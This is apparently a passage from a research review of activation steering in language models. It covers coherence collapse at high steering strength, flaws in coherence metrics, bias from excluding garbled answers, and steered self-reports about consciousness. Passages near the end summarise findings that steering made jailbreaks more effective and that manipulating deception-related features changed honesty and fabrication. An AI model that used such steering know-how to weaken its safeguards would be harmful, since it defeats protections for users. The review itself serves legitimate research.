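Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports an early and influential curve for the company's own model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, each at nine coefficients between −20 and 20. At each setting, they sampled ten answers per question on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5, which the researchers called a "sweet spot", and dropped sharply at more extreme values. They were surprised that all 29 features shared this range. An exam on medical research gave a similar range.

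Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of steering a feature for gender bias awareness while the model completes the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered six completions, with both male and female nurses. At a steering strength of 5, it wrote that "she answered politely" and briefly explained why people tend to call nurses "she". At 12, it ignored the nurse and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching. That answer is still mostly readable, but it no longer does the task.

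Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a qualitatively similar sweet spot in Llama 3.1 8B but objected that exam accuracy measures only whether steering has damaged the model. Steering a feature that has no effect would cause no loss of accuracy at any strength.

Anthropic found that raising a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. The same feature also changed anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. So although steering does little harm within the sweet spot, whether it does anything useful there depends on the feature.

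The coefficients that Ronge and colleagues found useful also varied widely. A coffee feature worked at 2, a sadness feature at 10, and a feature for phrases like "would have" at 15. When they asked the model to continue "My favorite sport is", steering with a tennis feature at 1 changed its answer from baseball to soccer, and it mentioned tennis only at 2. Anthropic's 29 features may have shared a range partly because they all came from one dictionary.

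### Traits rise and fall, while coherence only falls

Later studies scored the same answers for both the intended effect of steering and the damage it caused. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. Their 50 targets included double spacing, talking like a pirate, narcissism, and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on strength of the trait, coherence, and relevance to the question.

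The trait score rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at large coefficients. A few targets, mostly involving formatting, continued to benefit from stronger steering.

In the simplified theory, the probability of the target concept never falls as the coefficient rises. The inverted U doesn't contradict this, because the theory describes token probabilities, while GPT-4.1 scores whole answers. A model that repeats one boastful word may be producing more narcissism-related tokens, but it no longer sounds like a narcissist. A low trait score can mean that steering is too weak or that the text is incoherent, and you need the coherence score to tell which.

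Two of Bas and Novak's other findings are less secure. They report that personality traits peak lower and decay earlier than personas such as pirates, but elsewhere give personality traits an average score of 90.8 and those personas 67.1. These results are hard to reconcile, so their ranking of categories is doubtful. They also found, using a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients before quality collapsed. They attribute this to the stability that comes with more data, but the difference between the positive and negative averages also shrank as they added examples. Each unit of the coefficient therefore added a shorter vector, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

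In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. They used strengths from −5 to 5 and, for most settings, 250 articles. Steering towards a topic had little effect at strengths between −1 and 1, but a clear effect by 2. At 5, the text degraded so badly that the topic score fell too.

They describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering target, such as cheerful details missing from the article, and starts repeating words only at higher strengths. Readers can detect the inventions by comparing each summary with its source article, but a self-report has no such source.

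Coherence can drop abruptly. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts at each of several steering coefficients. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, and answers scoring above 50 passed.

| Coefficient | Answers that passed | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
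| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of the first 16 layers. These additions accumulate, so a coefficient of 3 here is a much larger intervention than a coefficient of 3 at one layer. In the table, the model is fully coherent at a coefficient of 1 and broken at 5, so a coarse sweep that tested only those two values would not show where the change occurred.

### How a fitted curve can mistake collapse for an effect

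Researchers often summarise a curve by its midpoint, the dose at which the response is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) used midpoints to test whether a coefficient chosen in ordinary chat still works when the model is an agent, calling tools and reading their results over several turns. Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, using 200 test items for each curve.

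Pinto estimated the midpoints by fitting a four-parameter logistic curve. Its standard form is:

response = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞) / (1 + (dose / m)^k)

Here r₀ is the response at zero dose, r∞ is the level it approaches at very large doses, k is the steepness, and m is the midpoint. When the dose equals m, the denominator is 2, so the response is halfway between r₀ and r∞. No choice of the four parameters makes the curve both rise and fall.

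When Pinto steered OLMo 2 7B towards refusal as an agent, the response reached 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to −0.005 at 43. (It can be slightly negative because it is measured relative to the unsteered model.) The response dropped because the text had become almost entirely incoherent, not because the model had started cooperating again. The share of coherent answers was 23% at a dose of 30 and 1% at 43.

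The best-fitting curve captured the fall in the measurements but not the rise, starting at 0.727 and ending at zero. Its midpoint, 37.1, lies between the last two doses tested and marks where the model broke down rather than where it began to refuse. The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fit implied that the agent needed a dose 20.4 higher. But based on where each set of measurements first crossed 0.5, the agent needed a dose about 3.6 lower. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions and did not treat the 3.6 figure as a correction.

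The last point, at a dose of 43, is based on just 2 of the 200 agent answers, because the response is calculated only from coherent answers. The software could not estimate the point's uncertainty from so few, so it substituted the smallest value it allowed. Since the fit gives more weight to points with less uncertainty, the worst-measured point received the most weight. Even the 0.995 at a dose of 30 is calculated from fewer than a quarter of the answers.

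Plotting coherence next to the response helps catch suspect midpoints, which lie beyond the steering strength where coherence collapses. It also helps to compare the fitted midpoint with the strength at which the raw measurements cross the halfway level. In two of Pinto's eight comparisons of chat with agent, the fitted midpoint and the raw crossing shifted in different directions. Both comparisons had already failed a separate test of the steering vector against random vectors of the same length.

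### Where collapse begins

The largest differences appear when researchers steer several models with the same coefficients. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four models with vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. They rescaled each vector to length 1, added it at three neighbouring layers around layer 20, and tried ten coefficients from −6 to 30. At each setting, the models answered 1,550 questions under five ways of handling stored memories about the user.

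Mistral 7B was reliable at every tested coefficient from −2.5 to 2.5 but failed at −6 and at 6 and above. Llama 3.1 8B was also reliable from −2.5 to 2.5. At 6 it was borderline, with 18% to 26% of answers unusable depending on how it handled memories, and at 20 it broke down completely. Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable across the whole range, up to 30. Activation length differs between the models, so the same coefficient is a different relative dose in each, which probably explains much of the variation.

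The layer and the sign matter as well. In a second test with 60 questions, Sharma and colleagues built a new vector at each of several depths and measured the percentage of unusable answers:

| Model | Coefficient | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +28 | 100 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −28 | 62 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | +28 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
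| Phi-3.5 Mini | −28 | 98 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6 | 100 | 48 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 | 85 | 47 | 32 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | +2.5 | 100 | 58 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the steering from layer 18 to layer 20 reduced Phi-3.5 Mini's unusable answers from 87% to 0%. At layer 18, Mistral produced 58% unusable answers with a coefficient of +2.5 and none with −2.5, but Llama at layer 20 did worse with the negative coefficient. A range of coefficients that is safe on one side of zero therefore may not be safe on the other.

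In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion. Compassion peaked at layer 29, and with high coefficients coherence deteriorated severely beyond layer 30. This is the reverse of the pattern in the table above, where later layers look safer.

The two studies scale their vectors differently, which may explain the conflict. Sharma and colleagues add a vector of the same length at every layer. Herbster and colleagues set the length at each layer to the distance between the average compassionate and average dismissive activations there. If this distance grows faster than the activations do in later layers, the same coefficient gives a larger dose relative to the activations.

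If a model's output stays coherent under strong steering at a given layer, that layer may also be hard to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which each of many refusal-related features reached a set level of effect. In Gemma 2 9B, 2.7% of features at layer 20 never reached that level within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. Even within a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, the coefficient needed ranged from 2 to 10 across features.

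The effect of a given strength also depends on the behaviour being steered. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries written by Llama 3 8B, quality stayed stable up to a strength of about 1.5 for sentiment but fell above 1 for toxicity. Toxic text hardly appeared until a strength of 2, when quality was already poor. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. The result fits the case Liu describes, in which the text degrades before the behaviour appears. A trained denial of experience might resist steering in the same way.

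Adding a prompt that asked for the behaviour made toxic summaries possible without a complete breakdown. For Gemma 3 12B, such prompts also reduced the steering strength needed for a given change in sentiment from about 1.5 to 0.5. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that the effects of a prompt and a steering vector add together.

Braun and colleagues also found that larger models withstood stronger steering. But they steered every model at the same raw strengths, and Wu and colleagues have shown that this can make model size appear to matter when it doesn't.

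### When a flat average hides changes

All these curves are averages over many prompts, so a flat curve does not mean that steering had no effect. Sharma and colleagues gave 50 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, each with a stored memory that contradicted the evidence, and used Gemini 3.7 Flash to judge whether the memory had misled the model. The model was judged misled on 74% of questions both without steering and at a coefficient of −1.5, even though the judgement differed on 12 of the 50 questions, six in each direction.

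The average changes only by the difference between the two groups:

change in average = (answers that switched on − answers that switched off) / all answers

With six in each group, the result is zero. Reporting both counts costs nothing extra when the same prompts are used at every coefficient.

Such switches have two possible explanations. The vector may push some prompts in the opposite direction to others, and Braun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Alternatively, any small disturbance might change answers that the model was already close to switching. Testing random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Sharma and colleagues did not test any.

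Averaging can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a model's answer to each of 100 prompts switches from "No" to "Yes" at one exact coefficient, and these coefficients are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The share of "Yes" answers will climb steadily from 0% to 100%, even though each answer switches abruptly. A smooth curve therefore does not show that a model's answer to any one question changes smoothly.

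### What carries over between models

The most consistent feature of the curves is that the target behaviour usually becomes visible before coherence collapses as the coefficient rises. In nine of the ten curves behind Pinto's main results, the behaviour reached its midpoint at a clearly lower dose than the one at which coherence had half collapsed. This gap can close, as it does in steering for toxicity.

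The shape of the curve also depends less on the choice of judge than its level does. Sharma and colleagues used three models as judges and found that the judges' estimates of sycophancy could differ by as much as 45 points, but the curves had largely the same shape.

Steering coefficients do not carry over from one model to another. For chat, Pinto's midpoints ranged from 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B, a factor of 479. Converting them to relative doses, by dividing each by the typical length of the model's activations, reduced the factor to 21.7, or to 2.7 without Gemma. Relative dose is clearly the better unit, but not a universal one. Activation length may be a poor measure for Gemma in particular, because Liu found that nearly all of it lies along one dimension in a smaller Gemma 3 model.

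A coefficient may not carry over even to another use of the same model. When Pinto turned the models into agents, the midpoint for Llama rose from 4.8 to 5.9, while Gemma's fell from 2,320 to 1,434. A comparison between chat and agent can therefore depend heavily on the dose chosen. For Qwen 2.5 7B steered towards refusal, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one dose and 0.84 times at another.

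## How is coherence measured, and what do the measures miss?

How much coherence appears to change with steering strength depends on the test used to score the answers. Researchers ask a language model or people to grade the answers, search for loops, count repeated words, calculate how likely the unsteered model would be to write the same text, or give the steered model exams. The same answers can all pass one of these tests and almost all fail another.

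### Grades from a language model

Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty and compassion. They had another model, GPT-oss-120B, give every answer two grades from 0 to 100, one for the target trait and one for coherence, which covered fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. The grading instructions reserve scores of 1 to 24 for nonsensical or off-topic answers and 85 to 100 for highly fluent ones.

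They then picked the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. That model averaged 95 on the honesty questions, so the cut-off was 85.5. Cao and colleagues instead applied their cut-off of 50 to each answer separately. An average can hide a few garbled answers. With a fixed steering coefficient, average coherence at the chosen setting was 89. If garbled answers scored 10 and the rest still scored 95, that average would mean about 7% of answers were garbled, and the setting would still pass the cut-off with up to about 11% garbled.

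A grader that reads one answer at a time also misses repetition between answers, so a model that gave the same polished account of itself in reply to every question could get a high coherence grade each time. Herbster and colleagues ran five-turn interviews in which a model had several failures to admit. Under fixed-coefficient steering, the model's coherence stayed close to that of the honest, unsteered model, but the steered model repeated itself from turn to turn more than it did under the two other steering methods they tried. They measured repetition by counting sentences close in meaning to one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts tend to rise as a conversation goes on, so they mean little unless compared with the unsteered model's counts.

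### Rules for loops and very short answers

Simple rules are cheaper than a grader and always give the same result. The standard detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined calls an output degenerate if any of these is true:

- It has fewer than 20 characters.
- The same word occurs at least six times in a row.
- The same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

These rules catch a model that repeats one word, but a comma is enough to make them miss incoherent text. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of Qwen3-1.7B together, its explanation of a car engine turned into "high-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure". The detector flagged none of the 12 engine answers. Another feature made the model write strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings,", which the detector also missed.

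The length rule can also reject good answers. "No, I am not." has 13 characters, so it counts as degenerate even though it clearly answers "Are you conscious?" A researcher who discarded such outputs would undercount short denials relative to longer claims of consciousness.

Overlong answers can also be a warning sign. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion with a fixed coefficient of 4 or more, average answer length rose from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Their limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of these answers were probably cut off.

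### Counting repeated words and phrases

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went back over all the outputs from which they had drawn conclusions and measured how varied the wording was. They used the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. They then compared steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts:

diversity = average type-token ratio with steering / average type-token ratio without steering

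They also called an answer intact if its type-token ratio was above 0.60 and no five-word sequence occurred twice. One steered answer included the sentence "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications" and began the next sentence with the same first five words. Those 15 words include 10 different ones, so their ratio of 0.67 passes. The loop detector also misses the repetition because no word follows itself, so only the five-word test detects it.

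The loop detector missed damaged answers when researchers steered the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen3-1.7B. They asked eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at each of five coefficients. At +500, a contemplative voice had largely replaced the usual disclaimer, and the detector flagged none of the answers. But diversity was 46% of its unsteered level, and only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Someone relying on the detector would have reported that steering changed what the model said about itself without damaging its answers.

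The audit covered three models. These are some of its results:

| Model and feature | Prompts | Coefficient | Diversity | Intact | Flagged by loop detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-disclaimer | Identity questions | −1,000 | 0.58 | 29% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-disclaimer | Identity questions | −500 | 0.94 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-disclaimer | Identity questions | +500 | 0.46 | 13% | 0% |
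| Qwen3-1.7B, self-disclaimer | Identity questions | +1,000 | 0.16 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features together | Practical requests | +500 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, self-disclaimer | Introspective questions | −400 | 0.36 | 0% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B, self-disclaimer | Introspective questions | −200 | 0.98 | 89% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, self-disclaimer | Introspective questions | +200 | 0.89 | 44% | 0% |
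| Llama 3.1 8B, AI capabilities | Introspective questions | +10 | 1.08 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AI capabilities | Practical requests | +10 | 1.09 | 83% | 0% |

The Gemma and Llama rows show that steering can change a model's answers without making it repeat phrases. Qwen wrote normally at −500, so the coefficient's magnitude alone doesn't explain its abnormal output at +500.

Diversity can also be misleading. When the researchers suppressed the three Qwen features together at −1,000, diversity was 0.95, close to normal, although the loop detector flagged 30.6% of the outputs. With one of the unrelated sets of three features, diversity was 1.17, although the detector flagged more than half of the outputs. One possible reason is that very short outputs have little room to repeat anything, which raises the average. Long answers reuse common words more than short ones do, so steering that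 only lengthens answers will lower the ratio.

The test for intact answers also penalizes recipes and instructions, which repeat phrases by design. In one Qwen condition, practical answers kept 92% of their normal diversity, but only 15.6% counted as intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the thresholds by looking at examples and have not checked them against human ratings. Comparing steered answers with unsteered answers to the same prompts is therefore more trustworthy than using the percentage intact.

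### How likely the unsteered model finds the text

Another approach is to feed the steered answer back to the model with steering switched off, and calculate how well the model predicts each token:

loss = −(1/T) × sum of log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the cross-entropy loss again, applied to the steered text. It can detect problems that the loop detector misses. With three features suppressed at −500, Qwen wrote placeholder recipes. The loop detector flagged few of the outputs in that condition, but their average loss was 1.41, compared with 0.32 for unsteered text, which means the typical probability of each token fell from about 73% to 24%.

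However, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this measure ranks outputs in the wrong order when used to detect a real change of voice, giving repetitive text a lower loss than a fluent answer in an unexpected voice. This happens because once a phrase has occurred a few times, the unsteered model assigns a high probability to it occurring again. When they amplified the three features together, raising the coefficient from +500 to +1,000 increased the share of outputs that the loop detector flagged from 0% to 100%, while the loss fell from 1.84 to 1.33.

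This undermined their search for other features that switch the model into a new, coherent voice. They tested the 50 features most associated with introspective answers, generating 12,000 outputs. Under a rule they had fixed beforehand, a steered condition qualified if it had few flagged outputs and a loss below twice the unsteered level. Only one feature qualified, and its outputs were the comma-separated junk, with a loss 1.3 times the unsteered level. The self-disclaimer feature at +500, which had prompted the search, failed with a loss 6.8 times the unsteered level.

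The researchers then dropped the loss requirement and looked for the largest changes in vocabulary. Reviewers assessed the ten most changed conditions, and all 20 verdicts were that the text was degenerate. The unanimity is less impressive because the reviewers had been told to reject by default. But separate labellers, who did not know which outputs were steered, also described the steered set as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten cases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen already repeats phrases at the strengths needed to change its voice, so the search provides little evidence about how common such switches are in other models.

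There is strong evidence that a low loss doesn't guarantee good text. The evidence that the measure rejects good text is weaker, because most answers in the self-disclaimer condition were damaged too. The clean change of voice in Gemma would be a better test, but its loss was not reported.

However, a model trained to deny having feelings will usually assign a high probability to its stock denial and a low one to a claim of feeling. A researcher who keeps only the likely self-reports will therefore tend to keep the denials, whether or not they are true.

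Likelihood is more useful for restoring a model's normal behaviour. Herbster and colleagues gave a model a malicious system prompt, steered it back towards honesty or compassion, and measured how likely the same model would be to produce the resulting text under a benign prompt. For the two steering methods that intervene only on tokens that look misaligned, likelihood was highest near the settings the researchers had chosen by other means. To make answers of different lengths comparable, they scored only the first 50 tokens, so the measure can't detect a loop that starts later.

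### Exam scores

Exams show whether a steered model can still do useful work. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses features and their strengths from a plain request such as "be funny". Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini graded the coherence of that reasoning from 1 to 5.

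| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% | 46.3% | 4.57 | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% | 73.4% | 4.95 | 3.89 |

Accuracy and coherence fell together on average, but the correlation between them across individual answers was only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. The least coherent answers were still right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent were wrong 10% to 30% of the time.

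Part of the fall in accuracy also counts incoherent text a second time, because Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherence. When they steered the smaller model to be "educational", accuracy dropped to 24.7%, about chance for four-option questions. This figure alone doesn't separate lost knowledge from lost formatting.

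A steered model can also lose ability while still getting good coherence grades. In experiments by Herbster and colleagues, fixed-coefficient steering lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of general helpfulness, even at settings that had passed the 90% coherence cut-off.

### Asking people

People rarely grade steered text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) recruited 190 native English speakers to rate texts from a version of Llama 3 8B steered towards six emotions. The vector was added at every layer, at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated each text's emotional intensity and comprehensibility from 0 to 7.

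Comprehensibility held up until a strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined, fastest for disgust and surprise. Steering towards surprise made the text harder to understand without making it seem any more surprised. The researchers had excluded strengths above 0.35, where early tests often gave badly degraded text, so the ratings do not cover text that had broken down completely.

Participants received almost no guidance on what "comprehensible" meant. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that some may have judged grammar and fluency while others marked down dense or abstract ideas. This inconsistency would be a serious problem for self-reports, because an answer about the model's awareness can be grammatical and still hard to follow.

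They also had the language model rate the comprehensibility of the texts it wrote, and its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strengths as the human ratings. This is encouraging for automatic grading, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic "quality ratings", but that figure is for ratings of emotion, as are the high figures for agreement between participants. The paper gives neither figure for comprehensibility.

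### Leaving out the incoherent answers

Once researchers have identified the broken answers, they usually exclude them. Lederman and Mahowald had Claude 3 Haiku sort every answer in their concept-injection experiments into one of five categories:

- coherent
- denies introspection
- garbled
- off topic
- hallucination

They calculated detection rates from the first two categories only. Keeping the denials is cautious, since dropping them would raise the detection rate. The last category's name is a little misleading, because a clear answer that reports the wrong injected concept counts as coherent.

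Stronger steering leaves fewer usable answers. Excluding garbled text is reasonable, since it contains no report to assess, but the remaining answers may not be typical. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions about its feelings at a low coefficient and again at a high one. The higher coefficient garbles some answers but changes none from "no" to "yes" or back. It garbles denials more often, as might happen if the vector works against the model's stock denial.

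| Invented results | Low coefficient | High coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 20 | 15 |
| Says no | 80 | 20 |
| Garbled | 0 | 65 |
| "Yes" as a share of coherent answers | 20% | 43% |
| "Yes" as a share of all answers | 20% | 15% |

The share of coherent answers that claim feelings appears to have doubled, though the model has not switched position on any question. The margin of error has also doubled, from about 8 percentage points to 16, because only 35 coherent answers remain.

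Two simple checks expose the problem. One is to compare only the questions that received coherent answers at both coefficients. In the example there are 35 of these, and the model says "yes" to 15 of them both times, so the apparent increase vanishes. The other is to calculate the lowest and highest rates that the missing answers would allow:

lowest = yes / all answers

highest = (yes + garbled) / all answers

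At the high coefficient, this gives a range of 15% to 80%, which is too wide to support any conclusion about the model's tendency to claim feelings.

The number of coherent answers in real experiments can be just as small. Lederman and Mahowald reported results for a steering strength only if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer. They injected 821 concepts at each combination of layer and strength, so a detection rate could be based on only about 41 coherent answers. They also required a peak detection rate of at least 25%, which left strengths 7 to 10 for Llama. This second rule is a sensible way to find strengths that work, but it selects results partly by the outcome being measured, so the average detection rate over those strengths will tend to be higher than over all the strengths tested.

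### When looping text looks like introspection

Broken answers can inflate a researcher's counts if they stay in the data. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing in a single reply. Dadfar steered some of the runs with a direction taken from introspective text, then counted words such as "shimmer", "pulse" and "void" per 1,000 characters.

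Nine of the 50 steered runs under the neutral prompt fell into long repetitive loops. Dadfar excluded them because looping itself raises the count of introspective words. A model stuck on "pulse" would produce about 167 introspective words per 1,000 characters, since each repetition takes six characters including the space. The remaining steered runs averaged 16.59, up from 13.84 without steering.

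In this case, including the loops barely changed the effect size, which was 0.62 standard deviations without them and 0.65 with them, but the reported p-value fell from 0.003 to below 0.00001. An ordinary t-test on 50 runs per group with an effect of 0.65 would give about 0.002, so the smaller p-value overstates the certainty unless it comes from a different test. Leaving out nearly a fifth of the steered runs also creates the selection problem described above.

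Repetition may affect Dadfar's main finding too. In unsteered runs, the more often the model used words like "loop" and "recursive", the more closely the length of its activation at one token tracked the length at the token before (a correlation of 0.44). Dadfar takes this as a sign that the words describe something real about the model's processing. But "pull", the prompt's word for each numbered observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure, which suggests that some of the relationship comes from the repetitive format. In favor of Dadfar's interpretation, the correlation for "loop" words almost disappeared in 25 ordinary texts on topics such as roller coasters and knitting, although those texts used the words about nine times as often.

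### Side effects that fluency tests do not cover

A model can write well and pass exams while steering changes some related behaviour that nobody checked. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé call the absence of side effects specificity, and divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity** means that the model still writes fluently and performs well on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviours, which the steering should leave alone, have not changed.
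- **Robust specificity** means that those related behaviours also survive unusual conditions, such as a prompt designed to trick the model.

The coherence measures described so far, and the exams, all test general specificity. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

In their own experiments, the researchers steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a prop knife for a play, while still refusing harmful ones. With a method designed to preserve those refusals, Llama 8B's accuracy fell by 1 percentage point on MMLU and rose by 2 on school mathematics. Its safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. But when the researchers put a jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's safeguards) before the same requests, steering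 lowered the safety score from 0.55 to 0.30. The other steering methods they tried, on this and three other small models, also made jailbreaks more effective.

The same three tests could apply to steered self-reports. If the aim is to weaken a trained denial of feelings, researchers could test control specificity by asking the model related questions with known answers, such as whether it has hands. Lederman and Mahowald asked a version of this question, and their steered model sometimes reported feeling as though it had hands. To test robust specificity, researchers could then check whether the model still gives correct answers when the questions are reworded or the conversation is leading.

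A model that passed all these tests could still give a fluent, false answer to the question the researcher cares about. In honesty experiments by Herbster and colleagues, coherence scores were nearly the same whether a model was instructed to be truthful or to deflect. The researchers told the model that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and then had the affected user ask about it. Without steering, a model instructed to be truthful scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence, while one instructed to deflect scored 24 and 94. The honesty grader could tell the answers apart because the researchers had given it a record of what happened.

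## How do a model's statements about itself change as steering gets stronger?

A model's answers about itself usually change well before its text becomes incoherent. As the coefficient rises, the model denies having feelings more often or less often, its numerical ratings go up or down, and it sometimes starts writing in a different voice. Which of these happens depends mostly on the vector. It is hard to tell where a new answer came from, because nobody has an independent record of what the model feels.

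### Claims of consciousness

Berg and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing. They then asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer "as honestly, directly, and authentically as possible".

The curves cover six features, with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". Each feature's coefficient ran from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten random seeds per setting. The model answered yes nearly every time when any one of the six was turned down, and mostly no when it was turned up. With only ten answers per point, the standard error can be as high as 16 percentage points, so the curves show a clear direction but not exactly where the answer flips or how abruptly.

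The rates of 96% and 16% come from a separate test in which Berg and colleagues picked two to four of these features at random for each trial. They set the chosen features all between −0.6 and −0.4 in 50 trials, and all between +0.4 and +0.6 in another 50. Three perpendicular feature vectors of equal length sum to a vector about 1.7 times as long as one of them, so the steering in this test may have been stronger than at any point on the single-feature curves.

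To test whether the features affect honesty in general, the researchers steered the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and it was more truthful under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. The researchers suggest that the features may lie on a general honesty axis, which would mean that the model is most honest when it claims to be conscious.

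But this check compares two steered models. Amplifying a deception feature could lower the score to 20% even if suppressing it did not make the model more honest, and only an unsteered score would show whether amplification, suppression, or both changed the result. With the features suppressed, the model still answered untruthfully more than half the time.

Subtracting a deception direction doesn't always make a model more honest. In another experiment, strongly subtracting one such direction raised fabrication scores from 6.2 to 35.8, while judged coherence fell to 80. A coherence score of 80 would easily pass the cut-off of 50 that Cao and colleagues used.

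Berg and colleagues don't report coherence at each steering coefficient. They chose the range because these features are reported to be most stable there, and their sample answers are readable. With the features suppressed, the model gave clipped replies such as "Yes. I am here. Now." and "Focus on the present state. Yes." The second reply repeats words from the opening prompt. With the features amplified, the model wrote that it was "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and that "My words are a fabrication of awareness." One would expect a deception feature to add words like "illusion" and "fabrication" to an answer on any subject, so these denials may partly reflect the feature's vocabulary.

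The study also did not test features unrelated to deception. Coefficients of −0.6 and +0.6 add vectors of equal length, so the opposite results at the two ends are unlikely to come from a general disturbance. But an unrelated feature could also happen to favour "yes" in one direction and "no" in the other. Without a sample of such features, it is hard to know how unusual an 80-point gap is.

Their main argument against the idea that steering just weakens a trained denial is that steering produced no claims of experience under three control prompts. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of prompts and steering add together in log-odds. Going from one end of the steering range to the other moved the rate of claims between 16% and 96%, which are log-odds of −1.7 and 3.2, a change of about 4.8. Suppose a control prompt starts 7 lower. The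 same steering would then raise the rate of claims from 0.02% to about 2%, and a set of 20 trials, the number they ran per condition, would contain no claims about two-thirds of the time. So steering could have weakened the denial under every prompt without producing any claims in the control trials.

Their tests on forbidden content support their claim somewhat more. If suppression had loosened all the model's trained restraints, it should also have made the model produce toxic text. Toxicity stayed at 1.00 on a five-point scale under suppression and rose to 2.05 under amplification. But 1.00 is the lowest possible score, so a small loosening might again have gone undetected.

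### Turning the disclaimer up and down

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took a more direct approach and steered the disclaimer itself, using Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature. They counted an answer as a disclaimer if it contained a phrase such as "as an AI" or "I don't have feelings".

| Qwen coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

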